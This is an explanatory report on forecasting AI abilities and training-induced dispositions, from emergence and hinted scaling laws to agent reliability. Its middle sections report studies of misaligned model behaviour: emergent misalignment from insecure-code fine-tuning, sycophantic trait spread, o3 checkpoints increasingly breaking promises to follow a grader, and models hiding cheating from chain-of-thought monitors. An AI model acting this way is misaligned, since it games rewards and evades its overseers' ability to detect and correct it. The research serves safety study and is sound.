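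Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong choices. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct choice from 20% to 30%, but raises that of one wrong choice from 15% to 35%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct choice a higher probability than before. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every choice changes.

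In 2022, Wei and colleagues judged the scoring explanation incomplete, partly because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The LaMDA result weakens that objection. Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict how large a model had to be for its score to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the scoring argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

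The two sides disagree more about what to call emergent than about forecasting. Both found progress in models that seemed to have made none. A forecaster still needs to measure that progress in small models and know how it translates into the score they want to predict.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Developers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a jump in ability comes from size or luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of a run. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

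At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and a developer who trains one model per size will usually see something close to that result. In a related counting task, one random seed gave a sudden jump as the models grew, while another gave a nearly straight line.

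Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no threshold. The two groups remained, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers used Qwen2.5, an existing model with 500 million weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some models scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid choice, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When the share of questions was above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion weights did so when the share was only 10%.

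The training losses of these models formed a single smooth cluster, so a forecaster could accurately predict the loss of such a run without knowing whether the model could answer the questions. The experiment is narrow, however, because all the models started from the same pretrained network and differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. They had ten training runs of each size, with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten runs learned to do this at 160 and at 410 million weights, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability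 of the correct number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues traced these jumps to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. Copying an earlier sequence requires some heads to find the matching place in the text and others to pick out what came next. They took a copy of the model from just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it, which produced most of the new ability. They concluded that learning these patterns is the bottleneck. Their evidence comes from small models and mostly single prompts, so harder abilities that combine many such parts might arrive more gradually.

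If runs split this way, their average score is a poor forecast for any one of them. Suppose 70% of runs acquire an ability and then score 90%, while the rest score zero. The average is 63%, but no run will score near that. The best forecast is a 70% chance of success, with an expected Brier score of 0.21, the same as for the biased coin. Weather forecasters estimate such chances from an ensemble of simulations, but a developer who trains a leading model only once has just one run to estimate from. Even ten runs would give only a rough estimate, since seven successes would be compatible with a true chance anywhere from 35% to 93%.

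Luck may matter less for abilities that a model can easily learn. In both studies, larger models succeeded more consistently, so the split was widest near the smallest size at which the ability could be learned. But forecasts of when an ability will arrive concern models near that size.

### Most tasks did not follow a regular trend

A sudden jump is only one way for a task to defy extrapolation. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict task performance from loss. They checked whether the results followed a curve of the form

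y = a·exp(cx) + b

where x is the loss on held-out text, y is performance on the task, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: performance got worse as the loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: performance changed direction, for example rising and then falling.
- Noisy: there was a trend, but the results were widely scattered around it.
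- Trendless: performance had no visible relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: performance stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The group a task falls into can change with details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one set of models and followed a clean curve in another. The two studies shared some training text but used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

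The choice of held-out text can even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection of training text appeared better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. Using compute instead of loss doesn't avoid the problem. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources and found that equal compute produced different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning.

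The 39% figure therefore describes one collection of models and tasks and one type of curve, not a general success rate for forecasts. It does show that a developer cannot assume a task will follow a trend just because the loss does, or because the same task followed one in someone else's experiment.

### Hinted scaling laws

If small models score zero, a forecaster can make the test easier until they don't. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, did this by giving models part of the solution. Their method has four steps:

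1. Choose a benchmark with a worked solution to every problem, and a series of small models trained in the same way as the planned large one.
2. Test each small model many times with different amounts of help. The hint level H is 0 for the original test and, in the simplest versions, 1 when the model sees the whole solution without the final answer.
3. Fit one formula for accuracy to all the results, with training compute and hint level as inputs.
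4. Put the large model's compute and H = 0 into the formula to get its predicted accuracy on the original test.

The formula is an S-shaped curve with a floor:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute. L and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve, F is the score that even very weak models get, and the three β coefficients set how compute and help combine. The important assumption is that help and compute can substitute for each other at a fixed rate.

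Suppose, for illustration, that F and L are 0, A is 1, β₁ is 2, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is −47.05. Using ten times the compute then adds 2 inside the brackets, and so does revealing a third of the solution.

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.09% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 0.6% | 11% | 72% |
| 10²² | 4.5% | 49% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 26% | 88% | 99% |

Suppose the forecaster has only the models in the first two rows. Without hints, their scores on a test of a few hundred problems would be hard to distinguish from zero. With hints, the scores differ widely, and the forecaster can use them to estimate the coefficients. The smallest model with the whole solution does as well as a model with a thousand times the compute and no help, so the formula gives 26% for the large model. If arrival means 50% accuracy, the formula also predicts that the ability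 will arrive at a little over 3 × 10²³ operations.

The hint has to reveal differences between models that all score zero without it. Suppose the experimenter gives the model the final answer with probability H and no help otherwise. Every model that scores zero unaided would then score exactly H, so the results would not show which model was closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that this type of hint cannot improve any forecast.

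They used three types that do distinguish between models. Truncation shows the first part of the solution, and masking shows the solution with some words hidden at random. In logit mixing, a stronger model, called the teacher, influences the choice of each token, and H sets how much weight the teacher gets.

### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained by one method with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. The researchers applied logit mixing to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models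 trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Assuming that the largest model would score no better than the small ones would have given an error of about 24 points.

They also compared hints with a two-step method, which predicts the loss on the worked solutions and then converts that loss into accuracy. With data from small models alone, this method predicted near-zero accuracy, which was 16 to 24 points too low. Adding data from other developers' stronger models corrected the conversion, but the predicted loss was still slightly wrong. The largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve relating loss to accuracy, where a small error in loss produces a large error in accuracy.

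For wider tests, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, which need no teacher. They added four families of released models, two competition mathematics exams and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across all tests, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

The comparison partly reflects how inaccurate the usual, unhinted scaling curve can be. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted almost 100% on the mathematics exams for a model that scored about 12%. The simplest baseline, a forecast of no change, would have missed by about 11 points, and the hinted forecast missed by only 3.

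### What hinted forecasts require

Chance variation between runs affects this method too. When the researchers averaged results from up to three seeds at each amount of compute, the logit-mixing forecasts for Delphi had a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points with one seed. The extra runs are small, so they need little compute, but averaging them cannot remove the chance variation in the single large run.

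A suitable teacher may be hard to find. For Delphi, it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was given the full solution. It had to do better on the test than the models under study and split text into the same tokens. A company building the most capable model yet may have no stronger model to use, although a weaker one with access to the solution might be good enough. When the researchers used a teacher from the same family as the released models they were testing, it often wrote unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint, and the forecasts were poor.

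Without a teacher, the two simpler hints had large errors beyond about ten times the compute. Masking's forecasts were too low and truncation's were too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. They may not cancel on another benchmark.

All of these forecasts were also made in hindsight. The large models already existed, and the researchers chose their formula after seeing the accuracy of models of every size, including the largest. A forecast recorded before the large model was trained, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, would be stronger evidence.

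The need for worked solutions is a more lasting restriction. The test must already exist, and a person or model must already have solved its problems in a way that a hint can reveal. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve. They suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful attempt and let the agent finish, but they tested only single questions. The method may help a developer estimate when models will be able to do a known dangerous task, but it can't identify an ability that nobody has thought to test.

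### Predicting the rest of a training run

Other methods look for signs of progress in a model's token probabilities, because a model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the steps before it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each token of expert solutions. It combined ten statistics, such as whether the correct token was among the model's top five, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, to produce 80 proxy metrics.

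These metrics ranked finished models well. Across 18 models and six difficult reasoning tests, a combination of them had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores on tests not used to choose the combination, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of one model's pretraining to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The proxy's mean error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tests, but it had the lowest average error because it avoided the large misses that the other two sometimes made. The best metric also differed from task to task, and the researchers did not test these forecasts on hard reasoning problems or across models of different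 sizes.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the score histories of 144 earlier training runs, each with results on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. Its inputs are the scores so far, the compute used between measurements, and the probabilities that the model being trained currently gives to about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

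The network's mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave those curves the true future loss. It also worked on tasks and types of model missing from its training data. About 90% of the improvement came from learning from past score histories, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Its uncertainty estimates were nearly calibrated, with ranges meant to contain 80% of the results containing 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

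| Method | What the forecaster needs | How far the forecasts reached | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints with a teacher | Small models trained in the same way, worked solutions and a teacher | Up to about 5,600 times the compute | 3.3 points on school mathematics |
| Proxy metrics | The early part of the same run and expert solutions | About 18 times the training steps | 2.4 points on multiple-choice tests |
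| Learned predictor | The first fifth of the same run and many past runs | Five times the training so far | 2.0 points on classification tasks |

The errors in the last column are not directly comparable, because some scores are much easier to predict than others. On MMLU, the learned predictor missed by 2.0 points, but always forecasting the average score from past runs would have missed by only 3.9. The Delphi models' score on school mathematics rose from almost nothing to 26%, so a 3-point error there is more impressive.

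The methods are also useful at different times. A developer could use hints to decide whether to train a large model. The other two methods can be used only after training has started, when the developer can still stop the run but has already chosen its size and data. No one has yet used any of the three to forecast, before a leading model was trained, that it would have an ability that smaller models of its kind appeared to lack.

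## Can a model's behaviour be predicted from how it is trained?

Researchers can sometimes predict the direction in which training will change a model's behaviour, but rarely the size of the change, and the methods proposed so far don't predict when it will happen. The results closest to a quantitative prediction come from a small model and follow the change one training step at a time.

A model's dispositions are what it tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Almost any capable model can write a program with a security hole or break a promise, and its users care about how often it does so unasked. Developers try to raise abilities and measure them constantly, but dispositions can also change as unintended side effects that nobody thought to measure. The simplest baseline forecast is that training changes only what it targets.

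### Insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour

That baseline failed badly when Betley and colleagues (2025) tested it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They took models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security holes. As expected, the models went on to write insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also gave toxic and harmful replies to general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that the behaviour went beyond anything in the training examples, not that it appeared in larger models.

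Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not either when the examples presented the code as educational, so the apparent reason for writing the security holes must matter, as well as the holes themselves.

Anthropic's persona selection model, proposed as a way to predict how assistants behave, suggests why. It holds that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that the assistant users talk to is one of them. If so, fine-tuning can change which character the network simulates. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious and would behave badly elsewhere, but showing a class a security hole doesn't make a teacher malicious. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion alone does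 not explain why training on secure code was harmless, so this account must also explain why insecure code is especially damaging.

Under either explanation, a developer can now anticipate that training a model on examples of harmful conduct with no innocent reason behind them may make it behave worse in other situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found the same effect in reinforcement learning, where training models to cheat for reward made them misbehave on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model no longer goes against its instructions by producing it. This resembles the educational framing, but it does not always prevent the harm from spreading.

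The size of the effect is harder to predict. It was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. Forecasters therefore need to know about the model as well as the examples, and neither explanation includes a formula for how much a given model will change.

### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, along with anything that tends to accompany them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that a pattern of thought becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to select it, and that its final frequency also depends on how likely it was before training.

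In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) turned this kind of selection into an equation. Give each answer a score s for some trait, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user's guess and 0 if it does not. The average score T is then the share of answers with the trait. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω, and these factors must average 1 because probabilities always add up to 1. The change in the trait is therefore

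ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where E is the average over the model's answers before the step. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. The full version has a second term, E[ωΔs], for cases where the score of the same answer changes during the step. That can happen if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, but not if it is a property of the text.

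Suppose a training step makes every correct answer 10% more probable and every wrong answer 15% less probable. Suppose also that half of the correct answers agree with the user's guess, compared with a fifth of the wrong ones.

| Kind of answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 1.10 | 33% |
| Correct, does not agree | 30% | 1.10 | 33% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 8% | 0.85 | 6.8% |
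| Wrong, does not agree | 32% | 0.85 | 27.2% |

Agreement rises from 38% to 39.8% in one step, although the reward depends only on correctness. This increase of 1.8 percentage points equals the covariance, 0.018. If agreement had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, its rate would not have changed.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. After 100 training steps, the researchers measured how much changing the suggestion changed the model's answer on 512 new questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the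 time followed almost every wrong one. A model that is poor at arithmetic does better by following suggestions that are right half the time than by guessing among four options, so following them tended to earn reward.

The changes calculated from the equation closely matched the measured growth of this habit in all three seeds. But ω compares the probability of an answer before and after the training step, so researchers can't calculate it until the step is over. To forecast the change, they would also have to predict which answers training will favour. And because they estimate the covariance from a sample of answers, a trait too rare to appear in the sample would seem to have no chance of spreading.

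*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tries to fill the first gap by using the reward itself. In this kind of training, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that scores answers. For a small step of size η, the expected amount of a feature f, such as the number of bullet points in an answer, changes by about

ΔE[f] ≈ η Cov(f, r)

where r is the reward. A developer can estimate this covariance from the current model's answers before training any further.

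The paper applies the idea to a developer who edits the reward model partway through training and continues for a few hundred steps. Each feature has a "price", defined as the average fall in an answer's score when someone deletes the feature and keeps every other character. Training also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. If training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, the predicted change in the features is

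Δf ≈ ΣΔp / β

where Δp is the change in prices and Σ records how the features vary together among answers to the same prompt. For example, suppose the edit raises the price of a bullet point by 0.01 and β is 0.1. If the number of bullet points has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 120 with the number of words, the forecast is 0.9 more bullet points and 12 more words per answer. The answers get longer even though the price of length has not changed.

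A developer can forecast the size of the effect in advance, but only for a small change. One more bullet point adds less to the score of an answer that already has a dozen, so the straight-line formula should overestimate the effect of a large edit. The developer must also have listed the relevant features beforehand, because a formula that includes only bullet points and length cannot predict dishonesty.

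### A model that increasingly followed its grader

Some dispositions don't show in a model's behaviour during training. Whenever the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards what users want, a model that tries to do what users want behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, call the second disposition reward-seeking. They measured it by changing what a model had learned about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

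The researchers used checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Fine-tuning seemed more reliable than putting the claims in a prompt, where the model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

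Both versions then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it, based on about 300 attempts in each case.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A forecast of no change from the early checkpoint would have been 62 points too low. Two checkpoints are too few to fit a curve, but the researchers also tracked the run with 14 coding tests. In these, the documents described preferences about style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader,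 the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Better learning of all the documents is therefore unlikely to explain the trend.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. On average, behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, because companies are using more reinforcement learning and because working out what the grader will reward earns high scores in many kinds of task. They don't predict how quickly it will increase. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and all the o3 checkpoints came from one run, so nobody knows how much the results would differ with another random seed.

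Reinforcement learning may also matter less for other dispositions. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traced most of the safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The company's own specialists had initially been wrong about which stage of training mattered most, and they did not want to extend the result to other companies' models. The finding does not contradict the o3 result, which concerns a different property in a run without safety training.

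### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, attempts to replace qualitative arguments about such changes with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, offers a hypothesis about one such pressure: reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning covers more varied environments (types of task, each with its own way of scoring attempts), because a strategy that works in many of them has an advantage.

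Simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 practice sessions. A trick that works in only one environment gets practice only there. A general strategy also benefits from sessions in other environments. Suppose each of those is worth half as much as a session in the same environment.

| Number of environments | Practice for each local trick | Practice for the general strategy in each environment |
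|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |

With 100 environments, the general strategy gets about 50 times as much useful practice as any local trick.

*Physics of RL* explores this competition with a toy model. It resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, whose simplest form is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, q₁ is the success rate of those attempts, and q₀ is the success rate of the others. If q₁ stays 0.1 above q₀, a pattern that starts in one attempt in 1,000 reaches half of all attempts after 69 units of time. A pattern that starts in one in a million takes 138. Making the pattern a thousand times rarer at the start therefore only doubles the delay.

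In practice, the model also gets better at succeeding without thinking about reward, which may close the gap while reward-seeking is still rare. The toy model includes this improvement and also lets practice in one environment help in others, so adding environments speeds up whatever transfers best. Reward-seeking then takes over above a critical number of environments. This number is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

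This holds only if reasoning about reward improves success on average and transfers between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that an attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all, and that learning a task directly doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour useful general abilities too, and a developer can't tell from the amount of variety alone which general strategy it will favour most. Another commenter thought the post's analysis should include how much training it takes to learn a skill. If a reward-seeker still has to master each task, it may do better to use its training on the tasks and skip the reasoning about reward.

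The author proposes building small models in which researchers can set or measure each strategy's advantage, learning speed and transfer, then checking whether training follows the equations. If it does, researchers could use the toy model to predict how common reward-seeking will become for a given starting model and set of environments. To predict when that will happen, they would also have to predict which environments companies will use and when.

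### Rewards that hide the behaviour

Developers often look for cheating in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If training penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. A developer who counted only the mentions would then conclude that cheating was declining and predict that it would decline further.

A developer can sometimes foresee the direction of such a change. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* sorts rewards by how they interact with the reasoning a task requires. "Aligned" and "orthogonal" rewards leave the reasoning readable, while rewards "in conflict" with the task can make it uninformative. In one example, a model has to track a coin through a series of flips but is penalised for writing too much, so it uses abbreviations that a reader can't interpret with certainty. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts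 can create a similar conflict. If a shortcut raises the model's score but mentioning it lowers the score, the highest-scoring attempts take the shortcut without mentioning it. In terms of the Price equation, unmentioned shortcuts then have a positive covariance with ω, while openly discussed ones have a negative covariance if the penalty is large enough.

A short trial might still mislead a developer about the direction. In experiments that rewarded agents for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor, a little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, and the hiding appeared only with more training. The framework does not predict how much training it takes before hiding begins, or how large the hidden share will become. But the direction alone gives a developer who wants to keep using the model's reasoning to detect cheating reason to avoid putting strong pressure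 on that reasoning.

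## How predictable is an AI agent's course through a long task?

An agent that does the same long task twice will usually take different actions each time, so a record of one run is a poor forecast of the next. Success or failure is easier to predict, because different actions can lead to the same result. The success rate over many attempts is easier still to predict, provided that the new tasks resemble those used for testing.

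### Why repeated runs diverge

Some of the variation comes from choosing tokens at random. Developers can often turn this off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, identical requests can produce different text.

The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down both times, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. A company's servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the model's additions. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore slightly change the model's probabilities.

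In 2025 the company Thinking Machines identified these changing batch sizes as the main cause. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, and that all the outputs matched once the calculations no longer depended on batch size. Full reproducibility added about 34% overhead.

Rounding errors change the text only when two tokens are almost tied and two runs choose different ones. Errors in a weather forecast grow steadily, but here the text stays identical until the runs choose different tokens. If this happens on average once in 10,000 tokens, two runs have a 90% chance of still being identical after 1,000 tokens, but less than a 1% chance after 50,000.

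When an agent generates a different word, it can take a different action. The model reads each action and its result before acting again, so two runs that open different files also base their next decisions on different information. The environment can also differ between runs, since web pages change, programs time out, and a customer may phrase the same request differently. Exact arithmetic can make a model repeat its output only when its input is also the same.

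### How much the paths differ

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Every task was run five times per agent, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

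The researchers compared runs by how often each type of action occurred and by how many edits it took to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, searches again, calculates and answers in one run, and in another it searches twice, opens the page, calculates and answers. The runs contain the same actions, so they match perfectly on frequency. But turning one five-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the sequences differ by 40%.

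Agents were much more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them. The amount of tokens and computation they used also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, whose web tasks can be done in more ways than tasks in an airline's booking system. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

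These comparisons cover whole runs, so they do not show at which step two runs diverge or how quickly the difference then grows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tracked errors step by step in a toy experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each network continue from its own previous steps. The share of the error that came from inconsistency, rather than from a steady tendency in the wrong direction, rose as the steps accumulated. In smaller networks, this share levelled off once they lost the correct path and stopped making progress. The experiment did not measure how quickly runs diverge for real agents, whose actions are less uniform and whose surroundings can change.

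### Predicting whether an attempt will succeed

Different paths matter less if they lead to the same result, but Rabanser and colleagues found that results were inconsistent too. For each task they calculated

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four have the same result, and 0.04 if only three do. Average scores were low for every model, including the newest.

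GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The result was therefore the same every time for about two thirds of the tasks, although the agent probably took different steps from run to run.

A forecaster could gain a lot by knowing the individual task. Someone who knows only the time horizon would forecast 50% for every attempt, for a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who also knew which third each task belonged to would make no errors on the two consistent thirds and score at most 0.25 on the mixed third, for an average of at most about 0.08. That is a forecast skill of at least 0.67 against the 50% baseline. Most of the uncertainty about an attempt therefore came from not knowing enough about the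 task, rather than from chance during the run.

The boundaries between these thirds are less sharp than they sound. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time, so some tasks that look certain would produce a failure with more runs.

An agent's own confidence is only a limited guide to whether it has succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues showed each agent the full record of its attempt and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to have succeeded. Recent models, particularly Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, keeping only the attempts that an agent rated highly hardly improved accuracy for most models and improved it modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The agents gave these ratings after finishing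 the task, which should be easier than predicting the result beforehand.

### Predicting a success rate

Repeating the same tasks is less informative about an agent's success rate than testing it on new ones. METR's usual calculation treats all runs as independent, which Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong". Their revised model allows results from repeated runs of the same task to be correlated.

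If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, two thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks. Six runs of one task then provide about as much information about the overall success rate as 1.4 runs of different tasks. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks six times each gets a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 2 points for running 600 different tasks once each. Repeating the same 100 tasks more times could not reduce the error below about 4 points, because it would add no information about other tasks.

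An agent's success rate may also change when users describe tasks in their own words. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments while keeping the meaning. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. There, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different search strategy, and the effects can build up over later steps.

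### A half-life for agents

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest formula for this, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Statisticians call this a constant-hazard model because the chance of failing in the next minute of work is always the same. The model follows if a task consists of many parts, the agent must complete all of them, and success on one part has no effect on the next. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

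Solving the formula for time gives the longest task that an agent can complete with probability q:

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

An agent with a half-life of 12 hours can complete tasks of 3.9 hours at 80% reliability, 1.8 hours at 90%, 10 minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the half-life formula is exactly right, that model's 80% time horizon could have been between 1.7 and 21 hours.

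The formula also predicts how long agents will take to reach high reliability. The 99% time horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% time horizon, so it must double just over six times to reach today's 50% figure. That would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time METR had reported when Ord was writing, and about 22 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for autumn 2026.

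Ord compared these curves with METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, despite having one fewer adjustable parameter. The fit was better for some agents than for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon was about a quarter of its 50% time horizon. The predicted ratio was about a third, and the difference is within the noise.

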